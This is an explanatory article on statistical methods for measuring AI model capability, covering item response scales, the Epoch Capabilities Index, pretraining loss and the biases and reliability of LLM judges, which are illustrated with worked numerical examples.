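A related check compares older and newer models of equal ability on a single item. Suppose 50 older and 50 newer models solved about the same share of the other items, but 40% of the older ones and 75% of the newer ones solve the item in question. The gap is 1.5 in log odds, or 3.4 standard errors. Psychometricians call such a gap differential item functioning. Testing 200 items at the usual 5% level would flag about ten by chance, and 50 models from four families provide less evidence than 50 unrelated ones.

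An item may be flagged because it leaked into the training data or because a new training method made a whole class of problems easier. The evaluator can tell which by writing fresh items of the same kind after the models' training cutoff. If the newer models do well on the old items but badly on the fresh ones, the old items probably leaked. If they do well on both, they have learned to solve that kind of problem.

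The second case has no purely statistical solution. Suppose half the common items test mathematics and half test recall, and the new generation appears 2.0 stronger than the old one on the mathematics items but 1.0 stronger on the recall items. Linking on all the items gives a difference of 1.5. Dropping the mathematics items as outliers would be arbitrary, because the recall items are just as far from the average. The evaluator has to choose which items to link on based on what the scale is meant to measure.

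### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied these ideas to AI progress as a whole. The best models score near 100% on most benchmarks within a year or two, so no single benchmark covers a long period. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale.

Their data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations of model and benchmark. Epoch ran some of the benchmarks itself with consistent settings, including the mathematics test FrontierMath and the science test GPQA Diamond. The other scores came from outside sources, whose settings varied. When a model had several scores on the same benchmark under different settings, they took the highest. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models do little to connect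 the rest.

The model is the two-parameter one, with a whole benchmark as the item:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fit minimizes the squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme parameter values.

The zero of the scale is arbitrary, as with Bradley–Terry ratings, and so is the unit, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Using a different benchmark for this changed the results little.

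On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. The best available model improved by about 0.55 a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The unit has no everyday meaning, so the team suggests comparing differences on the scale with the gaps between familiar models. A year's progress was about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

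How far to trust the scale depends on several checks:

- It accounts for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.
- It tracks METR's time horizons. The team fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the others, where it explained 85% of the variation. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%.
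- In 100 refits, each with some benchmarks dropped at random, the yearly improvement mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64.
- Benchmarks that leading developers report in their own publications gave capabilities 0.12 higher than benchmarks they don't report, or about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size, so this is weak evidence of tuning to the test.

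The checks support the rough order of models and the average pace much better than they support the exact spacing. Under a logistic curve, going from 90% to 99% is more than six times as large an improvement as going from 50% to 59%. Under a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the two improvements are equal. Ho and colleagues found that both shapes fitted about equally well (86.4% and 86.8% of the variation). The data therefore don't show which spacing is right near the ends of a benchmark, and the scale relies on other benchmarks to cover those regions.

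The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is hard to estimate because few models do well on them yet. The paper acknowledges that it probably overestimates their difficulty, because most of the scores lie on the flat part of the curve. These benchmarks matter most for ranking the best models. Older models are also hard to place, because data from before 2023 is sparse. A fit that included this data put the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at 1.0 and the step from an early GPT-3 model to GPT-4 at 0.6. Many users felt the earlier step was larger, and the team names the sparse data as one possible reason for the discrepancy.

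Using benchmark averages also brings back the problem of duplicates. If someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves, it counts twice in the fit, even though the halves contain no new answers. Question-by-question data would avoid this, but for many benchmarks nobody has published it.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether progress had sped up, and found a break in April 2024, after which yearly improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69. However, their method falsely detected a speed-up in 38% of simulations without one, and the April 2024 increase was just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. A forecast from data up to September 2024 would have underestimated progress over the following year, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

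Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* later found a 90% acceleration, also in April 2024, and noted a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. This makes a real change more likely, but the two measures aren't fully independent. METR's horizons come from software tasks, and the Rosetta Stone benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so both favor the skills that reasoning training improves most.

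### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a continuing version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. Two models now define the scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In a table from August 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with intervals of roughly 158 to 170. Epoch reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, the best models would take about 11 months to go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and two and a half years on one as shallow as WeirdML.

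The August table came from an older fitting method, which Epoch has since replaced with a Bayesian model that produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope at once. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says one reason for the change is that the new uncertainty estimates are better justified. The old table gave GPT-5 an interval of 147.3 to 156.3 even though its score was 150 by definition. Under the new method, the two fixed models have no interval, and each other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. If a new benchmark shows that GPT-5 was weaker than it seemed, GPT-5 stays at 150 and the scores of the models that aren't fixed change instead.

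An unchanged model can therefore get a new score. GPT-5 nano at high effort scores 138.8 in one of Epoch's tables and 140.9 in the August table. The cause could be new data or a change in how Epoch combines results. In the August table, for instance, GPT-5.5 has the same score at low effort and at the highest setting, because the index rates the model rather than each setting.

The results also depend on how perfect scores are treated. The new method uses a probability distribution that can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch records a score of 100% as 99.9%. The choice of cut-off matters, according to Tim H's *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026), and a calculation with Epoch's published formula shows how large the effect can be.

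When a model gets everything right, its estimated capability depends on whether the perfect score is recorded as 99.9% or 99.99%. On a benchmark where scores near the middle scatter by about 10 percentage points, choosing 99.99% multiplies the likelihood of a capability that predicts a score of 99%, relative to one that predicts 95%, by about nine. Those two capabilities are eight ECI points apart on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI. The model's other benchmarks would usually limit the effect, and Epoch requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it includes a model. But perfect results on 30 questions and on 3,000 are both recorded as 99.9%, although the second is much stronger evidence.

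A nearly saturated benchmark gives little information about the top models, even if none of them has a perfect score. *a benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on the hardest private part of FrontierMath would place a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75, while 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4. That calculation assumes scores are equally noisy at every level. Under Epoch's formula, scores vary less near 100%, so the uncertainty at 95% would be about 1.7 instead of 4. Neither estimate accounts for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape near the top. METR's researchers have run into the same shortage of hard tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

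### An index compared with pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, the main alternative to such an index, requires no panel. It measures how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

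In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan considers loss useful for research but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists two more: developers could shift the figure by changing the training setup or the test format, and a cap on loss could lead them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

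Kaplan's evidence comes from an index of the same kind as Epoch's.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than o3 but a much lower index score. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses, with index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

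This is good evidence that loss misses something important. How much it misses depends on the benchmarks in the index. An index with less mathematics and coding would probably put GPT-4o and o3 closer together.

Anthropic's scores are on a different scale from Epoch's, although both scales put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public data, so the two scales aren't directly comparable. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 18 points in Epoch's August table.

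Each company measures loss on its own code, so one can compare how fast two companies' loss curves fall but not the loss values themselves.

### More than one ability

All of this assumes that one number can describe a model, in which case the differences between its actual and predicted scores would be random. Ho and colleagues found patterns in those differences. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Claude models did better than their overall capability predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

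They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch, who found that it took only two dimensions to explain most of the differences in benchmark scores. One was close to general capability. Burnham named the other "Claudiness", which describes being strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

A single score for two such abilities depends on the mix of benchmarks. Suppose model X has a coding ability of 3 and a vision ability of 1, while model Y has 2 and 2.5. With ten coding benchmarks and five vision benchmarks, X leads on a plain average by 2.3 to 2.2. With five coding benchmarks and ten vision benchmarks, Y leads by 2.3 to 1.7. Epoch also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, which suit readers interested in one of those fields.

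*BenchMIRT*, published by the nonprofit Ai2 in September 2026, tested the assumption at the level of single questions. It fitted a statistical model that allowed for several abilities to 100 language models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was supposed to measure. The team found two dominant abilities, which they identified as safety and general reasoning, and found the same two when they repeated the analysis from scratch.

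(The selection of benchmarks made that split likely. Ten of the 16 came from a safety suite, and the other six measured reasoning. A collection with vision or long software projects might have split differently.)

More surprisingly, scores on BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, depended much more on reasoning than on safety. One of its questions, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book a ride, requires the model to keep track of who did what, and a weak model can fail just by losing track. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge and counts a refusal or a wrong answer as the desired result, so models that reason better tend to score lower. Epoch's model allows only positive slopes, so it would have to treat these reversed scores as noise.

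Even so, the fit of the Rosetta Stone scale shows that a single score can rank models fairly well across general benchmarks. The score is least reliable for a model whose training differed from that of the panel models, because the scale assumes that skills go together as they do in the panel.

### Short tests calibrated on older models

Item response models can also make tests cheaper. An adaptive test chooses each question according to how the candidate has done so far. Under the two-parameter model, the information in one answer is

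a² · p(1 − p)

which is the Bradley–Terry result multiplied by the square of the slope. The best question is therefore a steep one that the candidate has about an even chance of solving. A fixed short test instead picks a small set of questions in advance and predicts the full score from them. Ai2 used a one-ability model in its earlier Fluid Benchmarking, which selects questions to suit the model being tested.

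Both kinds of test rely on difficulties estimated from models that already existed, and errors in those estimates matter most for very strong new candidates, where evaluators most want the savings. An adaptive test gives such a candidate the hardest questions, which only one or two of the old models solved. With the panel of 50 in the earlier table, each of those difficulties has a standard error of about 1. If the errors were independent, their average over 20 questions would have a standard error of 0.22, or 39 rating points. That is less than the candidate's own sampling error on 20 questions, about 78 points, but it shifts the scores of all strong candidates given those questions in the same direction, so testing more candidates doesn't reduce it.

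The selection also adds a bias. A program that selects questions with steep slopes will tend to choose those whose slopes were overestimated by chance, so it will overstate the precision of the result.

A fixed short test can misestimate a new model's full score even when the difficulty estimates are perfect. Suppose a full test is half mathematics and half recall, and the designers keep 20 questions, 15 of them mathematical, because those separated the old models best. The old models were about equally good at both kinds of question, so the short test predicts their full scores well. If a new model solves 90% of mathematics questions and 60% of recall questions, it would score 75% on the full test but 82.5% on the short one.

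Calibrating on models released before a certain date, then predicting the full scores of later models, would be a fairer trial than splitting the panel at random. A random split wouldn't reveal this problem, because the calibration and test halves would contain the same kinds of model. Running a few new models on the full test whenever training methods change would show whether the short version still works.

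## When models judge models stronger than themselves

A test with an answer key can grade a candidate of any strength, but a model judge usually has no key. The candidates evaluators most want to rank are the newest ones, which may be better at the task than the judge.

A judge's competence is how well its verdicts separate good answers from bad ones. When answers are either right or wrong, two rates describe competence: the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both rates into its estimate of a candidate's accuracy. A judge's bias is the part of its error that depends on something other than quality, such as an answer's length, position or author. A judge that decides by coin toss has neither competence nor bias, while one that is right 97% of the time is competent but still biased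 if all its mistakes favor its own developer's models.

Instructions can reduce a judge's bias, but they can't teach it a subject it doesn't know, such as tax law. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), the small model Gemma 4 26B scored 51.0% on a test of authority bias, the tendency to trust an answer because it invokes an authority. When the prompt named and described the bias, the score rose to 74.8%.

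Correcting a bias can also discard real information. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a length correction on summaries where human raters also scored the longer ones higher. The correction lowered the judge's success at picking out the best summaries from 52% to 43%.

### A 70% judge and a 95% candidate

Suppose a judge can solve 70% of a set of yes-or-no problems. It grades a candidate by solving each problem itself and accepting answers that match its own. The scores it gives depend on how much its mistakes overlap with the candidate's.

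| Candidate's true score | Score from the judge, if their mistakes are unrelated | Score from the judge, if the candidate solves everything the judge solves |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 68% | 75% |
| 90% | 66% | 80% |
| 70% | 58% | 100% |

If the candidates' mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, every gap between candidates shrinks to 40% of its true size, but the order stays correct. In the last column, the order is reversed. The 95% candidate matches the judge on the 70% of problems that both solve and on the 5% that both get wrong. The 90% candidate scores higher because it shares more of the judge's mistakes, and a candidate that makes exactly the same mistakes as the judge scores 100%.

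*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this reversal for yes-or-no problems, and cites earlier work showing that a better classifier is mostly better case by case. Real rankings are distorted less than the proof allows. When Dorner et al. used Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the knowledge test MMLU, to grade the test's top ten models, the order was badly scrambled but not reversed.

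A judge can have high agreement with human raters and still rank models incorrectly, because its disagreements can all favor the same model. GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench matched the experts' 85% of the time. In the worst case, a judge with that agreement rate could overrate one model by 15 percentage points and underrate another by 15, so it would only be certain to rank two models correctly if they were more than 30 points apart. To be certain of ranking models two points apart correctly, it would need agreement above 99%.

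Judging can still work if checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, a judge can multiply the proposed factors of a large number it couldn't factor, or run a program it couldn't write. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges built around explicit checks like these. If our 70% solver could recognize right and wrong answers 98% of the time, it would score the two stronger candidates at 93.2% and 88.4%, close to their true scores and in the right order. The other remedy is to give the judge a correct answer.

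### The limit on saving labels

An evaluator who doesn't trust the judge can have experts label a small random sample of answers and use it to correct the judge's scores. With N answers graded only by the judge and n graded by both, the estimate of the candidate's true score is

(judge's average on the N answers) + (average of true score minus judge's score on the n answers)

The second term measures how much the judge over- or underrates this candidate, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. A bad judge just makes it noisy. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, and a refined version of it gives the judge's scores more weight the better they track the true ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method beats the refined version when the labelled answers are a random sample and both scores are right-or-wrong. Even with unlimited verdicts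 from the judge, n labels do the work of at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's score and the true one. They then prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the candidate is right. Such a judge can at best halve the number of labels.

Suppose a candidate solves 95% of 1,000 problems, and a judge flags all 50 mistakes but also flags 50 correct answers. The judge is right 95% of the time, as often as the candidate, but half of its flags are false alarms, and only experts can tell which. The table shows how many labels it takes to measure this candidate's score with a standard error of one percentage point.

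| Judge | Agreement with the truth | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 475 |
| Accepts every answer | 95% | 475 |
| Right on 70% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones | 70% | 458 |
| Flags all 50 mistakes and 50 correct answers | 95% | 250 |
| Flags all 50 mistakes and 5 correct answers | 99.5% | 45 |

The judge that accepts everything agrees with the truth 95% of the time and saves nothing. The 70% judge saves 17 labels.

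The limit doesn't apply to the last row because the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the candidate. More generally, Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with ε times as many mistakes as the candidate can multiply the value of the labels by at most 2/ε. So the limit doesn't apply to tasks that are much easier to check than to do, tasks with a well-trained specialist judge, or candidates much weaker than the judge. Smarter sampling could also help, since the theorem assumes that every answer is equally likely to get a label. But when Dorner and colleagues divided the questions into groups and sampled within each, the judge still rarely more than doubled the value of the labels for the strongest models.

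In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. The factor then slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, which is five points less accurate, but not when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5. The theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the candidate, so it applies to new models as well as these older ones.

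Estimating the correction once, on last year's models, and applying it to this year's saves far more labels but gives up the guarantee. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of the old models' correct answers and 15% of a new model's, perhaps because the new model uses unfamiliar methods, the old correction leaves the new model's score about ten points too low. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that, for this reason, comparisons between models are more fragile than single scores.

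*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) suggests using a cheap judge's scores only to decide which of two answers is better. In a public sample where GPT-4.1 nano was the judge and GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85, so small differences in score meant little. On 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt, the judge tied 23 and got 22 of the other 26 right. But 18 of those 22 were comparisons with a deliberately unhelpful model. On the other eight untied pairs, the judge was right four times, no better than chance. A judge can therefore order answers well overall and still be useless for close comparisons at the top of a ranking.

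### Judges with the right answer in hand

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tests how having a correct answer affects a model's judging. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, three annotators marked each answer, and five of the models then served as judges.

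The table shows how well three of the judges told a correct answer from an incorrect one when shown one of each, measured by Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement with the experts and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Could it answer the question itself? | No reference answer | Its own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
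| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference, the judges were good only on questions they could answer. With an expert's answer, they were nearly as good on the others. (Some of the first gap may come from the questions themselves, since those that defeat a judge are probably harder to grade too. But the questions stay the same across each row, so difficulty can't explain the improvement from the reference.)

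The results with the judge's own answer as the reference are relevant to the common practice of having the judge answer the question first. For example, Arena-Hard's instructions tell the judge to write its own answer and then compare both candidates with it, according to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). This probably helps on questions the judge can solve, but on the rest it gives the judge a wrong answer to compare with.

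A wrong reference can be worse than none. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average agreement when marking single answers was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with the expert's reference, and 0.21 with a version that the researchers had edited to be wrong. With GPT-4o's own answers, which people had confirmed were correct, it was 0.61. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the reference being right, whoever wrote it, and it may be enough for a person to check a model's solution instead of writing one. The check is necessary because models' references are often wrong. When Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4 reference answers supplied with their 40 MT-Bench questions, they found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15.

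Reference answers can also reduce the work of labelling, but only for questions with a definite answer. Experts write or check a reference once per question and can reuse it for every later candidate, whereas under the label-saving limit they have to mark a fresh sample of answers for each new candidate.

In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), a judge given expert solutions to programming-contest problems graded models' written plans for solving them. It agreed strongly with an expert on whether a plan was correct, but less consistently on how serious the errors were. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that a judge given only a reference answer marks a valid answer wrong if the reference doesn't include it. A very strong candidate is more likely than a weak one to find a valid answer that the reference's author missed.

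### Preference for its own family

Judges may also favor their own answers or those of models by the same developer. The crudest measure of this bias compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with those it gives other models' answers. This can mistake quality for bias, since a strong model's answers may deserve the higher scores.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) shows how misleading it can be to measure self-preference by comparing a judge's scores for its own work with its scores for other models' work. Among ten judges that rated work including their own, Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap in its own favor, but nearly all the other judges also rated its work among the best. The researchers found no self-preference after adjusting for quality and excluding two judges that gave high marks to almost everything.

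A better measure holds the answers fixed and varies the judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked the same unlabelled answers to medical questions. Judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.31). Without a list of grading criteria, seven of the eight still favored their own answers. The 1.27-place figure includes each judge's own answer, so it doesn't show that judges favor answers from other models in their family as much as their own.

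Even this measure counts some incompetence as bias. A model that has learned a wrong dosage will give it when answering and approve it when judging, no matter who wrote the answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability. If the rates were 40% and 34%, only the six-point difference would count as self-preference.

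With several judges and candidates, a regression can estimate the preference. For two candidates g and h, the simplest version is

log odds that a judge picks g = (g's strength − h's strength) + f if the judge is from g's family, − f if it is from h's

Suppose g's relative picks g 62% of the time, a lead of 85 rating points, and h's relative picks each half the time. The formula gives g a true lead of 42.5 points and each judge a family preference of 42.5. But the votes would be the same if g and h were equal and only g's relative were biased. A judge from a third family can distinguish the two cases. If it picks g 56% of the time, the even split is about right, and if it picks g half the time, only g's relative is biased. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies how family preference is confused with quality in a panel where judges from every family see the same comparisons and none grades its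 own answers. It finds that this confusion can be corrected without trusted scores for every answer.

Judges' leniency towards their own model families can have little effect on a ranking. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, fitted such a regression, with separate terms for each judge's strictness and each candidate's quality. Judges were modestly more lenient towards their own families, but adjusting for this left the order of the models much the same. Correct reference answers help here too. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were their own, and that providing an expert's reference answer reduced the difference.

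### Panels of judges

Using several judges spreads the risk of relying on one. Verga and colleagues proposed this in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), they found that several small judges from different model families can agree with people more closely than a single large judge does.

Later work has mostly been about how much a panel can add. If nine judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time and eight of the judges are wasted. Between these extremes, k judges are worth about

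k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

independent ones, where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured r at 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind would never bring the total above 1/r, or 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items, where independent mistakes would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.

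*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat more diverse panel, whose ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones. It also shows that ignoring the overlap between judges can make a difference look statistically significant. On one set of 100 pairs, the difference was 2.03 standard errors, just past the usual threshold, when all 1,000 votes were counted as independent, but 1.52 when each pair was counted once.

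Asking one judge repeatedly adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) took the majority of five verdicts from the small model Qwen3 1.7B, which raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The correlation between the model's repeated errors was at least 0.94. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent either. Similarly, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels on all seven datasets that used graded scales.

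*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding questions to a test doesn't reduce the error caused by disagreement between judges, because a judge's taste affects every question. Using different judges can average out their individual tastes, but not a mistake they all share.

A mixed panel also reduces family preference without removing it. If three judges from different families each add 42 rating points to candidates from their own family, the panel adds about 14 points to each of the three families. This doesn't affect comparisons among those families, but it puts a candidate from a fourth developer at a disadvantage of about 14 points. An evaluator can avoid this by leaving out each judge's verdicts on its own family, provided the remaining judges are about equally good.

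### Weighting unequal judges

A plain average gives a poor judge as much say as a good one. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(a − b)))

Here a and b are the candidates' strengths, and γₖ is how sharply judge k tells candidates apart. If A is one unit stronger than B, a judge with γ = 2 prefers A 88% of the time, a judge with γ = 1 73% of the time, and a judge with γ = 0.25 only 56% of the time. When the candidates are evenly matched, a verdict from the judge with γ = 2 carries four times as much information as one from the judge with γ = 1, for the same reason that a steep test item is more informative than a shallow one.

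Maximum likelihood estimates the strengths and the γ values together, without needing any correct answers. As with the scale for 38 benchmarks, the unit and the zero point are arbitrary, so the researchers fix the average logarithm of γ at zero and make the strengths sum to zero. The estimates approach the true values with more comparisons, provided the candidates aren't all equally strong and the statistical model is correct.

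In simulations where the statistical model's assumptions held, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true strengths about 95% of the time. Intervals from the ordinary Bradley–Terry model contained the true strengths less often as the data grew, because they narrowed around the wrong values.

On early Chatbot Arena conversations, with 20 models and ten judges, weighting raised the rank correlation with human voters from 0.970 to 0.996. GPT-4 moved from third place to first, matching the human ranking, but its lead over Claude v1 was 0.003 with a margin of error of about 0.21, so the two were effectively tied. The paper also reports narrower confidence intervals with weighting (0.264 on average, against 0.278), but the two sets of scores are on different scales. The weighted scores run from −0.58 to 0.73 and the unweighted ones from −0.82 to 1.11. As a share of each range, the weighted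 intervals are wider, at about 20% against 14%.

Xu, Tan and colleagues also collected comparisons of 45 models by 18 judges. They found that weighted rankings from part of the data were closer to the full-data ranking than unweighted ones were. But they compared each method with its own full-data ranking, so this test measures stability, not accuracy.

The method's main weakness is that γ rewards agreement with the rest of the panel. If seven of ten judges overrate long answers, the fit will treat length as strength and give the three better judges low weights. This matters most at the frontier, where the only judge able to follow a difficult solution may disagree with the rest. A small set of expert-labeled answers would show whether the judges with high weights are also accurate.

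### When the judge changes

Developers retire judge models too, and the replacement may grade differently. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that scores for single answers would probably fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge changed.

A newer judge isn't necessarily better. Yang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four datasets with human or expert labels. On the three datasets of paired answers, they made 18 comparisons between neighboring sizes or releases. After correction for the number of tests, only two showed a statistically significant improvement, both between the two smallest Qwen models. Successive MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points. The latest release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on one dataset when the two answers swapped places.

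Two judges that are each right on 80% of the same yes-or-no questions could disagree on up to 40% of them. Replacing one with the other can therefore reorder the candidates, even though the judge's measured accuracy stays the same.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) looked for this directly by comparing the scores that old and new versions of three open-weight judges gave to a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals. The rank correlation in the table is Kendall's.

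| New version of the judge | Average shift, in standard deviations | Rank correlation, old with new | Share of the top 30% that changed | Change beyond rerunning the same version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 14 points |

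The last column is important because the same judge can grade the same proposals differently the second time. Regrading with the old version would have produced about two thirds of the turnover with Qwen. With Gemma, nearly all of the turnover came from switching to the new version.

The three updates caused different problems. Qwen's mostly shifted the whole scale, which an evaluator can correct on average by subtracting a constant. Gemma's average hardly moved, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, so no single constant corrects both. Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific critique of each one, so somebody reading only the critiques wouldn't notice. Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating for Qwen, grading everything again for Gemma and rejecting the new judge for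 Mistral.

Commercial judges also change when they are updated. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five updates on essay scoring and found that the judge's severity changed every time. Agreement with human raters rose when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, then fell when 4.6 replaced 4.5.

Re-grading stored answers separates a change in the judge from a change in the candidates. Suppose model A scored 70 in January and model B scored 78 in June, after the judge had changed. The evaluator has both judges grade both sets of answers:

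| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's stored answers | 70 | 75 |
| Model B's answers | 74 | 78 |

The answers in each row are identical, so any difference along the row comes from the judge. The published scores differ by eight points. B's improvement accounts for three or four of those points, and the change of judge accounts for the rest. Re-grading the same answers can also show the effect of changing the judge's instructions. *Who Drifted* (2026) re-graded stored answers once with a smaller model and once with the same model under a stricter prompt, since either change can look like a decline in the system under test.

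The stored set has to resemble the answers the new judge will grade. On 48 stored proposals, Zhang and Yang found GPT-5.5 stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, and the two versions put 12.5% of the proposals on opposite sides of the pass mark. On a larger pool, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and the disagreement was 33%, which recalibration reduced to 19%. A set of last year's answers could also miss a shift like Gemma's, which went in opposite directions for weak and strong work. The evaluator should therefore add some of the best current answers, have each judge grade the set twice to measure how much its grades normally vary, and include enough answers with expert labels to tell which judge is more accurate.

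## Disagreement between models as a signal

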